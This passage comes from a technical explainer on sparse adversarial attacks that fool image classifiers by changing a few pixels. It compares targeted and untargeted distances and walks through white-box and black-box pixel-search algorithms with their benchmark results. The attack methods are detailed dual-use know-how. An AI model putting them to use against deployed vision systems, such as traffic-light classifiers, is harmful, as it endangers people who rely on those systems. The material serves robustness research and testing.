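We can expect the gap to grow with the number of classes. Suppose we add a class to a classifier without changing the other scores or the output for the original picture. Every picture with a wrong output still has a wrong output, and some others may now have one too, so the untargeted distance falls or stays the same. The target's score must now exceed one more score, so the targeted distance rises or stays the same.

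The five-pixel example shows both effects. Without class C, changing pixels 2 and 3 would make the network output B, and changing any single pixel would not, so the untargeted distance and the distance to B would both be 2. Adding C lowers the first to 1 and raises the second to 3. In practice, engineers train a new network when the list of classes changes, so the scores of the other classes change too.

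Zhou and colleagues recently tested this by running the same searches on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. They measured the median share of channel values changed. RLGPA, their own search, uses only the network's final label. The other two searches in the table are white-box.

| Search | CIFAR-10: any wrong class | CIFAR-10: chosen class | Ratio | ImageNet: any wrong class | ImageNet: chosen class | Ratio |
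|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 0.13% | 0.36% | 2.8 | 0.01% | 0.09% | about 9 |
| PGD₀ | 0.68% | 1.56% | 2.3 | 0.05% | 0.37% | about 7 |
| RLGPA | 0.26% | 0.85% | 3.3 | 0.04% | 0.34% | about 9 |

The ratio rises from about 3 on CIFAR-10 to between 7 and 9 on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratios are rough because the shares are rounded. For σ-zero, the true ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 19, but even 6 is well above the CIFAR-10 figure. The gap is just as clear when the number of changes is capped. When σ-zero could change at most 0.1 per cent of the values in an ImageNet picture, it made a ResNet50 network output a wrong class for all the test pictures, but the chosen class for only 60.5 per cent. For RLGPA, the figures were 89 and 3.5 per cent.

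The figures from Heshmati and colleagues support the prediction less clearly. With their own search, the ratio for the least likely class was 2.7 on CIFAR-10, and 4.0 and 2.4 on the two ImageNet networks. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in picture size, subject and the networks used, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of classes. A cleaner test would be to train networks on the same pictures, once with few labels and once with many.

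The gap seems to grow much more slowly than the number of classes. Suppose the distances to the wrong classes were independent and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With 9 wrong classes, the closest would be at a tenth of the maximum on average and a random one at half, a ratio of 5. With 999 wrong classes, the ratio would be 500. Carlini and Wagner's ratios for random targets were about 2 and 8.5. One likely reason is that the distances are not independent, because every wrong class's score has to exceed that of the same original class.

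Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, offer a theoretical link between the number of classes and the targeted distance. They argue that changing about m input values should be enough to reach any chosen class in a network with m classes. The argument applies to networks that are piecewise linear, which means that within a small region around any picture, each score changes in proportion to the changes in the input. It goes as follows:

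1. Take a picture from the target class and note its m scores. The aim is to give the original picture exactly the same scores.
2. Pick m input values to change. Finding changes that move m scores in a given direction means solving m equations with m unknowns, which is almost always possible.
3. Move the scores a short way towards the goal. When the picture enters a region where the proportions are different, solve the equations again and continue with the same m inputs.
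4. L0 counts each input once, however often it changes, so the total never exceeds m.

In practice the method needs one spare input to avoid getting stuck at the border between two regions, so it changes m + 1 inputs for a network with m classes. Shamir and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network with ten classes. They turned a "7" into every other digit by changing the same 11 pixels each time, but they found no solution with 10 pixels.

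The number m + 1 is a poor predictor of distances for real pictures. In the argument, values can go beyond black and white, which valid pictures cannot. Within the valid range, Carlini and Wagner changed an average of 16 pixels for a random digit and 33 for the hardest. But a targeted search does not need to match all m scores, since the target only has to come first. For ImageNet, m + 1 is 1,001 changed values, but σ-zero's median for a chosen class was about 135, if the pictures were the usual size.

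### Similar classes

A long list of classes also tends to contain close relatives, such as two kinds of shark, which should be easy to confuse. Heshmati and colleagues saw this on two ImageNet networks that rank highly for resistance to adversarial examples. When their search allowed any wrong class, it ended at the label closest in meaning to the original. However, they show only two pictures, and the search changed groups of neighbouring pixels instead of minimising the number of individual pixels changed.

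The examples from Wicker and colleagues fit this only in part. Turning a great white shark into a tiger shark took the fewest pixels of the four ImageNet examples, but the search also turned a crutch into a bakery. Classes that are similar to a network may not look similar to people. By contrast, a search for the least likely class usually targets a class unrelated to the image. Heshmati and colleagues, for example, targeted "vacuum" for a picture of a chickadee, a small bird.

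### Tables of class pairs

A source-by-target table shows which errors are easy to cause, which a single average hides. It has a row for each original class and a column for each target class. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* and used it to make such tables for handwritten digits. They tried to turn each of 10,000 MNIST test pictures into each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5 per cent of the pixels. About 97 per cent of the 90,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 32 pixels. The table lists the digits that stood out.

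| Digit | As the original class | As the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | hard to leave | easy to reach |
| 1 | easy to leave | very hard to reach |
| 2 | hard to leave | did not stand out |
| 7 | easy to leave | very hard to reach |
| 8 | hard to leave | easy to reach |
| 9 | easy to leave | easy to reach |

The table is not symmetric. Turning a "1" into an "8" was easier than turning an "8" into a "1". The search probably caused part of this asymmetry, because in this experiment it could only turn pixels white. MNIST digits are white on black, so the search could add strokes but not erase them. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network labels an all-black picture "1" and an all-white one "8", which fits this explanation.

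Even a perfect search could produce an asymmetric table, although L0 distance is symmetric. The distance from "1" to "8" is the number of pixels that must change in a real picture of a "1" before the network labels it "8", however odd the result looks. The distance from "8" to "1" is measured from a real "8" instead, and real pictures of one digit may lie further from the boundary than those of another.

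The results also depend on the search and the network. Papernot and colleagues found a "7" easy to turn into other digits, but when Carlini and Wagner tried one picture of each digit, turning a "7" into a "6" was perhaps the hardest case. Carlini and Wagner's search could darken pixels as well as lighten them.

Average distance alone can mislead when some attempts fail, since the failures are usually the hard cases. Papernot and colleagues therefore defined a hardness measure that combines distance and success rate:

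H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where s is the original class, t is the target class, τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. To estimate it, they ran the search with nine different limits, from 0.3 to 38.3 per cent of the pixels, and added up the area under the resulting curve. Suppose three limits give success rates of 20, 60 and 100 per cent, with average changes of 1, 3 and 5 per cent of the pixels. The hardness is 0.4 × (1 + 3)/2 + 0.4 × (3 + 5)/2 = 2.4 per cent. The measure has a weakness: if the success rate for a pair never gets beyond 30 per cent, the area covers only that range, and the pair can look easier than it is. The limits therefore have to go high enough for nearly every attempt to succeed.

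Hardness can only be calculated after running the searches. To predict it in advance, Papernot and colleagues defined the adversarial distance A(X, t) of a picture X from class t. It uses the gradients at the unaltered picture to find the pixels that would raise the target's score and lower the total of the other scores if they became brighter:

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of such pixels ÷ number of all pixels).

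If 196 of the 784 pixels in a digit qualify, the adversarial distance is 0.75. A value near 1 means that few pixels help, so the target should be hard to reach. The measure doesn't count changed pixels, despite its name. Averaging the distance over 1,000 pictures gave a table much like the hardness table. For this test, the researchers counted pairs of pixels, because JSMA changes two at a time. They also proposed using the smallest adversarial distance over all pictures and targets to measure a whole network's robustness.

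Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the searches to see why some pairs were harder. For the hard pairs, it took more changes before the network stopped outputting the original class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of changes for all pairs. On this evidence, competition from third classes, like C in the example, explained little of the difference between digit pairs. The researchers connect the result with the network's greater confidence in some original classes, which could explain why some digits are hard to leave, but not why "1" and "7" are hard to reach from so many digits. The target may also affect the first stage, because a search aimed at "1" chooses pixels that favour "1", and these may do little to lower the original class's score.

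### Which distance to measure

The untargeted distance is the right measure of general fragility because it shows how close a picture is to any error. A proof that no change of up to d pixels produces a wrong class also rules out every chosen wrong class within d pixels. But when the untargeted distance is small, a particular wrong class may still take many more pixels to reach.

When one error is far more harmful than the rest, the tester should measure the distance to that class. An average over random targets would mix the harmful error with harmless ones, and on ImageNet the harmful class would be only one of 999 possible targets. If several errors are equally harmful, the tester can accept any of them and measure the distance to the closest one. This distance lies between the untargeted distance and the distance to any one of those classes.

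The digit tables show that the original class matters as much as the target. For traffic lights, the most useful figure would be the average number of pixels changed to get a correctly classified red light classified as green, with a separate figure for the reverse error. Wicker and colleagues' average of 3.23 is a different measure because it included pictures that didn't show red lights.

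## How do searches that can read the network's gradients find the pixels?

The search has to decide which pixels to change and what colours to give them. A white-box search can use the network's gradient for both decisions. It runs the network forwards to get the scores and then backwards to get the slopes, which together take about as much computing as three ordinary classifications. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gives 3,072 slopes, one for each channel value. Without the gradient, testing a change to each value separately would take 3,072 classifications.

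### Why the gradient alone is not enough

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. If a pixel differs from the original by 0.2, raising the difference to 0.3 doesn't change the count, so the slope is zero. When a pixel first leaves its original value, the count jumps by one, so the slope there is undefined. Matyasko and Chau (2021) point out in *PDPGD* that ordinary gradient methods therefore cannot minimise the L0 distance directly.

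There are also too many sets of pixels to try them all, and the best set may leave out the pixel that looks best on its own, as with pixel 2 in the five-pixel example.

Even for one pixel, the gradient can be a poor guide. It describes the effect of a very small change, but these searches often push a pixel all the way to black, white or a pure colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the resulting error. Let g be the slopes of the margin for the pixel's channel values and v the changes to those values. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v, which is each slope times its change, added up. The true change Δm satisfies

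|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC ÷ 2,

where C is the number of channels and λ is a limit on how fast the slopes themselves change as the pixel changes. Suppose a black pixel in a greyscale picture has a slope of −2. The gradient predicts that turning it white will lower the margin by 2. If λ is 6, the error can be as large as 3, so the margin could fall by 5 or rise by 1.

### What the search tries to lower

Each search needs a number, called a loss, that falls as the picture gets closer to the desired output. An untargeted search can use the margin. For a target class t, Carlini and Wagner use

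targeted loss = highest logit among the classes other than t − logit of t.

Each of these numbers drops below zero when its search succeeds. In the earlier example, the "no light" logit rises from 0 to 2.5. This lowers the margin to −0.5, so an untargeted search succeeds, but it also raises the targeted loss for "green" from 1 to 1.5.

Another common loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the softmax gives a class. An untargeted search raises it for the correct class, and a targeted search lowers it for the target. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in targeted searches that minimised the L2 distance on MNIST. Cross-entropy led to changes 25 to 29 per cent larger than the logit difference did. Three losses based directly on the probabilities often failed, and some versions failed for more than 80 per cent of pictures when the target was the hardest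 class. Near the original picture, the target's probability is almost zero and small changes barely affect it, so its gradient gives the search little guidance.

### Adding pixels two at a time

Papernot and colleagues designed JSMA for targeted searches. It starts with no changed pixels and adds two in each round. For every pair of pixels p and q, it computes two totals:

α = the slopes of the target's output at p and q, added together,

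β = the slopes of all the other classes' outputs at p and q, added together.

The pair's score is −α × β if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise. A high score means that brightening both pixels should raise the target's output and lower the total of the other classes' outputs.

The program turns the best pair white, removes both pixels from the candidates and computes the slopes again. It stops when the network outputs the target, the number of changed pixels reaches a limit, or no candidates remain. In the MNIST experiment with a limit of 14.5 per cent, it could run for at most 56 rounds and change 112 pixels. A reversed version of the score finds pixels to darken.

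JSMA scores pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and a second pixel has slopes of −0.5 and −6. The first pixel fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second because it slightly lowers the target. Their slopes add up to an α of 4.5 for the target and a β of −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair meets both conditions and scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

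The total β is a crude measure of how the other classes respond, since the target only has to beat the highest of their scores. Carlini and Wagner point out that when JSMA uses logits, it may reject a pixel that raises the target by 10 because the pixel also raises the least likely class by 15, even if that class could not become the top class. In the five-pixel example, every pair scores zero for target B because class C gains exactly what class A loses, so JSMA cannot rank the pairs, although changing three pixels is enough to reach B. If JSMA uses probabilities instead of logits, the outputs always add up to 1, so β is always −α and the score is α².

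JSMA never restores a pixel it has turned white, so a poor early choice still counts towards the final number of changed pixels. It is also too slow for large pictures. Carlini and Wagner used ImageNet pictures with 268,203 channel values each, which gives about 36 billion pairs to score in every round. They could not run the method on these pictures, and its success rate dropped sharply when they scored single values instead.

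### Starting with every pixel and removing them

Carlini and Wagner's L0 search is also targeted, but it works in the opposite direction. At first it may change every pixel, and it then removes pixels from the set one by one:

1. It looks for a small change that makes the network output the target, using only the pixels still in the set. Here it measures size by the L2 distance, which does have a useful gradient.
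2. For each pixel, it multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the loss, to estimate how much the pixel contributes.
3. It returns the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and removes it from the set for good.
4. It repeats these steps, starting from the solution it has just found, until step 1 fails.

Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.8 where the slope is 0.1, and another has changed by 0.2 where the slope is 2. Multiplying change by slope gives contributions of 0.08 and 0.4, so the search removes the first pixel, even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner instead removed the pixel with the smallest change, the L0 distances were 1.5 times as large.

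Step 1 minimises the squared L2 distance plus c times the targeted loss, which is zero once the target class ranks first. The weight c starts very low, such as 0.0001, and doubles until the search succeeds. If c is too low, the image hardly changes, but if it is too high, the search moves too quickly towards the target and makes unnecessarily large changes.

The search stops when it can no longer find a way to reach the target after removing the next pixel. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a completely different set of pixels might be smaller. Repeating the L2 search for every removal also takes a lot of computation, especially on ImageNet.

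### Treating the boundary as flat

SparseFool, from 2019, minimises the L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes. It builds on DeepFool, an untargeted L2 search. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat and steps towards the nearest one, then repeats because the real boundaries curve. According to Matyasko and Chau, SparseFool uses DeepFool to estimate the shape of the boundary nearby, then finds the smallest L1 change that reaches it while keeping every value between 0 and 1.

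A small L1 distance often means few changes. Suppose three values have slopes of 4, 3 and 1, the margin has to fall by 5, and each value can move by at most 1. The smallest L1 solution moves the first value by 1 and the second by 1/3, and leaves the last unchanged. The smallest L2 solution changes all three, by 0.77, 0.58 and 0.19.

The smallest change by L1 distance can still differ from the smallest by L0. Ten changes of 0.05 have an L1 distance of 0.5, so an L1 search would select them over a single change of 0.6. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) therefore classifies SparseFool as an L1 method, although researchers often use it to look for attacks that change few pixels.

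### Cutting the change down to k pixels

Croce and Hein's white-box method, PGD₀, directly limits the number of changed pixels to a budget k that the tester sets in advance. In each round, the program takes a gradient step that raises the cross-entropy of the correct class. This step usually alters every pixel. The program then moves any value outside the valid range back to 0 or 1, keeps the changes in only k pixels and restores the others to their original values.

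To choose the k pixels, the program calculates a gain for each one. For a greyscale pixel,

gain = (stepped value − original value)² − (stepped value − valid value)².

For a colour pixel, PGD₀ adds up the gains of the three channels. Suppose the gradient step moves one pixel from 0.9 to 1.6 and another from 0.3 to 0.7. The first can only go up to 1, so its gain is 0.7² − 0.6² = 0.13. The second keeps its new value, so its gain is 0.4² = 0.16. With k = 1, PGD₀ keeps the change to the second pixel, although the gradient step moved the first one further. This rule gives the valid picture with at most k changed pixels that is closest, in L2 distance, to the result of the gradient step.

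Each step takes little compute, but the tester has to run the search again for every value of k. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also objects that methods of this kind first take a step that changes every pixel, then cut it down to a few. They rely on the gradient to predict the effects of full pixel changes, which it does badly.

### Making the count smooth

Minimum-distance searches don't have a fixed k, so they need another way to discourage extra changes. Matyasko and Chau's method, PDPGD, first takes a gradient step on the loss alone. It then restores every pixel whose largest channel change is below a threshold to its original value. With a threshold of 0.2, it restores a pixel whose channels have changed by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, but keeps all three changes if they are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3. The threshold rises while the network outputs a wrong class and falls while the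 output is still correct.

Cinà and colleagues combine a threshold with a smooth version of the count in σ-zero. If x is the change to one channel value, the smooth count adds up

x² ÷ (x² + σ)

over all channel values, with σ set to 0.001. The table shows the result for four values.

| Size of change | Contribution to the count | Slope of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.7 |
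| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smooth count is 2.00, while the true count is 3. The slope is far steeper for the change of 0.01 than for the one of 0.8, so gradient descent shrinks small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. The squared L2 distance has the opposite effect, because its slope is steepest for the largest changes.

σ-zero minimises a loss plus the smooth count divided by the number of channel values. While the network outputs the correct class, the loss is the margin plus 1. Once the output is wrong, the loss is zero and the search only reduces the count. If a reduction makes the output correct again, the loss returns. This alternation means that σ-zero, unlike Carlini and Wagner's search, doesn't need to find a suitable weight for every picture.

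Gradient descent on the smooth count leaves many tiny nonzero changes, and each still counts as a change. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, so in the example above only the change of 0.8 would remain. If the network still outputs a wrong class, the threshold rises by about 0.01, and otherwise it falls by the same amount. Both the steps and these adjustments shrink during the search. The program returns the misclassified picture with the fewest changes it has found, usually after 1,000 steps.

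σ-zero counts channel values. ATOS, the search by Heshmati and colleagues, can use a similar count for whole pixels. Each pixel adds

1 − exp(−s ÷ 2w²),

where s is the sum of the squared changes to its three channels and w sets how sharp the count is. With w = 0.1, a pixel adds 0.99 if one channel changes by 0.3 and 1.00 if all three do, so changing the other two channels costs almost nothing. The search starts with w at about 1.7, where the count behaves much like the squared L2 distance and is easy to minimise. It then halves w in stages until the result is close to a true count. At the end, it rounds the values to the 0-to-255 scale, which removes the tiny changes that remain.

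### Swapping pixels within a fixed budget

A fixed-budget search can also change k pixels from the start and keep trying to improve the selection. Sparse projected gradient descent, from 2024, gives each pixel an adjustable score that determines whether it is selected. The program alternates between gradient steps on the scores and on the new colours, and draws a new selection when it stops making progress.

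The program accepts every step, even one that makes the loss worse. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls it the strongest earlier white-box search for a fixed pixel budget, but it did badly on two CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained using the same search. When allowed to change 20 pixels, it left 75 to 84 per cent of the pictures correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, a black-box search that doesn't use gradients, left 35 to 61 per cent.

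The same paper, from November 2026, introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient only to choose what to try next:

1. It starts with k random pixels in random colours, and computes the margin and the gradient.
2. For each unchanged pixel, it predicts how much the margin would fall if the pixel took its best colour. For each changed pixel, it predicts how much the margin would rise if the pixel went back to its original colour.
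3. It picks some unchanged pixels to add and the same number of changed pixels to drop. The choice is random but favours pixels with better predictions.
4. It classifies the new picture. If the margin has really fallen, it keeps the swap and uses the new gradient. Otherwise it undoes the swap, and avoids the same pixels until a swap succeeds or it runs short of pixels to try.

The best colour depends only on the signs of the slopes. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, with slopes of −1, 2 and 0.5. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8, lowering green to 0 should lower it by 1.8, and lowering blue to 0 should lower it by 0.25. GRS would therefore turn the pixel pure red, which should lower the margin by 2.85 in total.

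The search follows the predictions more closely when it drops pixels than when it adds them. An unchanged pixel whose prediction is two standard deviations better than average is 1.6 times as likely as an average one to join the selection, while a changed pixel whose prediction is better by the same amount is 7.4 times as likely as an average one to leave. At first GRS swaps about 80 per cent of the selection in one step, and later only one or two pixels at a time.

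### When the gradient misleads

The researchers based these rules on measurements taken partway through trial searches on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks. They compared the predicted effect of each change with its real effect. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist other kinds of adversarial example, the correlation for adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. On ImageNet it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On the two networks trained with sparse projected gradient descent, pixels that were predicted to help more tended to help less.

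The pixels predicted to lower the margin most could be the worst ones to change. On two ImageNet networks, the top 0.1 per cent were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the steepest slopes were also the ones whose slopes changed most as the pixel changed, and the error bound is loosest for such pixels.

Other uses of the gradient were more reliable. On the four ImageNet networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping a pixel, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. The gradient was also useful for choosing a colour. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the predicted best colour out of the eight with every channel at 0 or 1 was correct in 26 to 36 per cent of cases, against 12.5 per cent for a random guess.

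The researchers then removed parts of the search one at a time to see how much each contributed. The table gives the resulting rise in robust accuracy, in percentage points. A larger rise means that removing the part weakened the search more.

| Change to the search | Five CIFAR-10 networks | Five ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every swap | 11.5 to 29.2 | 9.1 to 24.0 |
| Allow repeated tries of the same pixels | −0.3 to 4.0 | −0.1 to 2.0 |
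| Give new pixels random colours | 0.9 to 2.5 | not tested |
| Choose pixels without the gradient | 0.5 to 1.3 | not tested |
| Ignore the gradient altogether | 1.3 to 5.9 | not tested |

(The last three rows start from an earlier version of GRS that did equally well on CIFAR-10.)

Checking each swap against the real margin mattered far more than the gradient did. Without the check, an additional 9.1 to 29.2 per cent of all the pictures stayed correctly classified. A calculation in the paper shows why. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the budget is 20 pixels, and the search needs 10 helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information, a search that accepts every step finds a working selection at most once in about 70 million steps. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

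One result remains unexplained. On one of the two networks trained with sparse projected gradient descent, none of the measurements suggested that the gradient was useful for single moves. Yet GRS left 3.4 percentage points fewer pictures correctly classified than Sparse-RS did, and it did worse without the gradient.

### Setting a target class

Most of these searches can aim for either a chosen class or any wrong class if the tester changes the loss and the test for success. The table shows which goal each search was built for and how to adapt it.

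| Search | Built for | How to search the other way |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | chosen class | try every wrong class and keep the smallest change |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 search | chosen class | try every wrong class, or use the margin as the loss |
| SparseFool | any wrong class | aim for the boundary of the target class, even if another is closer |
| PGD₀ | any wrong class | lower the target's cross-entropy |
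| PDPGD | any wrong class | use the targeted loss |
| σ-zero | any wrong class | use the targeted loss, and add 1 until the output is the target |
| ATOS | chosen class | reset the target at every step to the most probable wrong class |
| Sparse projected gradient descent | any wrong class | use a targeted loss for both kinds of step |
| GRS | any wrong class | use the targeted loss for the predictions and to accept swaps |

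Trying every class soon takes a lot of computation. Matyasko and Chau did this with JSMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on a version of ImageNet with only a few broad classes, they tried just the second most probable class.

Cinà and colleagues define σ-zero only for untargeted searches, but Zhou and colleagues have since run it towards chosen classes, in the experiments that compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. They did the same with PGD₀, as did Heshmati and colleagues. The GRS paper reports only untargeted searches. Its measurements of the gradient's reliability also use the untargeted margin, so the best balance between following the gradient and choosing at random could differ for a chosen class. The check in step 4 would work the same way, because it compares real losses and does not depend on the gradient's predictions.

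## How do searches that see only the network's outputs find the pixels?

A tester without access to a network's parameters can still send it pictures and read its outputs. Each picture sent is a query, and the effort a black-box search takes depends mainly on the number of queries.

A query gives more information when the network returns probabilities rather than only the most likely label. Suppose a network gives a red light probabilities of 67 per cent for "red" and 24 per cent for "green", and changing one pixel moves them to 60 and 31 per cent. The probabilities show that the change brings the image closer to being classified as "green", while the label is "red" both times and shows only that changing this one pixel was not enough.

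A search can use the network's scores to estimate the gradient. It shifts the whole picture slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. This works badly when few pixels may change. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) gave PGD₀ estimated gradients and 100,000 queries per picture. With 150 pixels, PGD₀ forced a randomly chosen ImageNet class for only 0.4 per cent of pictures on one network and 1.4 per cent on another. The more successful methods change a few pixels outright and compare the scores.

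### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues describe a candidate change with five numbers: the pixel's column, its row, and its new red, green and blue values. A three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers. Their program improves the candidates by differential evolution, which breeds new candidates from old ones:

1. It creates 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each candidate, it picks three candidates a, b and c at random and makes a child, a + 0.5 × (b − c), number by number.
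3. It queries the network with each child. The child replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the target's probability exceeds 50 per cent, or for at most 100 rounds.

The paper prints a plus sign between b and c, where the standard formula has a minus. If a, b and c are in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child is in column 13. While the candidates are spread out, b − c is large and the children land far apart, but the steps shrink as the candidates gather around a promising pixel. A full run takes about 40,000 queries, but on three CIFAR-10 networks the average was between 12,400 and 20,000.

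Su and colleagues used two versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The version from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, includes rotated, clipped and blurred pictures and some with random bad pixels. They also kept Kaggle pictures that the network misclassified, treating the network's label as correct, but took only correctly classified pictures from the original version. The table gives the percentage of one-pixel searches that succeeded.

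| Pictures | Goal | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle version | chosen class | 19.8 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Kaggle version | any wrong class | 68.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Original version | chosen class | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Original version | any wrong class | 22.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 |

The paper's headline figure of 68 per cent therefore comes from the noisier pictures. On the original pictures, changing a single pixel was enough to cause a misclassification in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and attempts to reach a given target class failed about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers cut the search to 300 candidates and 50 rounds to save time, which may explain some of the drop for chosen classes.

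The average of about two reachable classes per picture, mentioned earlier, also comes from the Kaggle version. In one extreme case, a picture of a dog could be turned into any of the other nine classes. The success rates on the original pictures imply an average of only 0.3 to 0.5 reachable classes per picture, or 1.4 to 1.8 among pictures whose class one pixel could change. Cats turned into dogs far more easily than into cars, and ships often became aeroplanes but the reverse was rare.

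Su and colleagues tried three and five pixels only on the Kaggle pictures. Changing three pixels produced the chosen class in 40.6 per cent of searches and some wrong class for 86.5 per cent of pictures. With five pixels, the figures were 44.0 and 86.3 per cent. Five pixels could never do worse than three if the search were perfect and the network and pictures were the same. According to the text, both tests used AllConv, but a caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel test. A different network would explain the small fall from 86.5 to 86.3 per cent. Otherwise, the search must have missed some solutions, or the pictures differed.

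*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019), a follow-up, gives a more regular series of results. Using differential evolution on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, it made a ResNet output some wrong class for 24 per cent of them by changing one pixel, 70 per cent with three, 75 per cent with five and 79 per cent with ten. The rates for CMA-ES, another evolutionary method, were 12, 52, 73 and 85 per cent, so it did worse than differential evolution with one, three or five pixels and better with ten.

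On ImageNet, Su and colleagues tested only one-pixel changes, on 150 pictures and an older network, AlexNet. All the searches were untargeted, meaning that they lowered the correct class's probability instead of raising another's. They succeeded for 16 per cent of the pictures, with an average of 25,600 queries, and the winning class had only 23 per cent confidence on average. Because no search aimed for a particular class, the results don't show how often one pixel could force a chosen ImageNet class.

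Differential evolution is still the usual choice for one-pixel searches, according to *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies.

### Trying every pixel

For an image as small as CIFAR-10's, trying every pixel can take fewer queries than an evolutionary search. Setting each colour channel to its minimum or maximum gives eight extreme colours, so testing all of them at every pixel takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries, fewer than the average evolutionary run. The same outputs can be used for all nine target classes. However, this method misses any pixel that works only with an intermediate colour.

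CornerSearch, a black-box method that Croce and Hein published alongside PGD₀, begins this way. If no single change works, it ranks the changes separately for each wrong class, by how far they raise that class's logit relative to the original class's. It then combines k changes drawn at random from the top 100, where the change ranked i has probability

(201 − 2i) ÷ 10,000.

The best change comes up in 1.99 per cent of draws and the hundredth-best in 0.01 per cent. For each class, the program tries 1,000 combinations with two pixels, then with three, and so on up to 50. It does not build on earlier combinations, so a bad early choice cannot limit later ones. It made a CIFAR-10 network output a wrong class for 99.6 per cent of pictures, changing a median of two pixels.

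The method scales poorly. On ImageNet, the first stage alone takes 401,408 queries. When Croce and colleagues allowed it 450,000 queries and 150 pixels, it forced a chosen class for 2 per cent of pictures on ResNet-50 and 3 per cent on VGG. They point out that its designers intended it for untargeted searches. The ranking is also based on the effect of each change alone on the unaltered picture, which probably doesn't predict well what 150 changes do together.

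### Random swaps

Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues proposed instead, is a fixed-budget search. It starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them, changes the same number of other pixels, and queries the network. It keeps the swap if the loss has fallen and undoes it otherwise. The loss is the margin in an untargeted search and the target class's cross-entropy in a targeted one.

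The search swaps fewer pixels at a time as it goes on. With 150 pixels on ImageNet, an untargeted search starts by swapping about 22 at a time and ends with 2. A targeted search starts with 7 or 8 and ends with 1.

Undoing bad swaps is what makes random choices workable, as in the earlier example from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and a budget of 20 that must include 10 helpful ones). When j helpful pixels are already in the selection, a random one-pixel swap is an improvement if it drops one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels outside. The expected wait for that is

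20 × 1,004 ÷ ((20 − j) × (50 − j)) steps.

The wait is 20 steps for the first helpful pixel and 45 for the tenth, and the ten waits add up to the 300 steps given earlier. A blind search that accepts every step cannot accumulate progress, and has to hit ten helpful pixels at once. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 they are, so its chance at each step is at most

184,756 × (50 ÷ 1,024)¹⁰,

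or about one in 70 million.

The example unrealistically assumes that all helpful pixels help equally. Still, it suggests why a chosen class takes more queries. If only 15 pixels helped towards that class instead of 50, the same formula would give about 1,470 steps.

The measured gap is much larger than that. The table gives results for Sparse-RS with 150 pixels on two ImageNet networks. A failed search counts as using its full limit of 10,000 queries if untargeted or 100,000 if targeted.

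| Network | Goal | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | any wrong class | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| VGG | random chosen class | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| ResNet-50 | any wrong class | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| ResNet-50 | random chosen class | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The median number of queries was 197 times as high for a chosen class as for an untargeted search on VGG, and 142 times as high on ResNet-50. The means were 58 and 40 times as high. This is the cleanest comparison available, because both kinds of search used the same networks and pixel limit. With the lower limit of 50 pixels, even untargeted searches became harder, with medians of 88 queries on VGG and 150 on ResNet-50.

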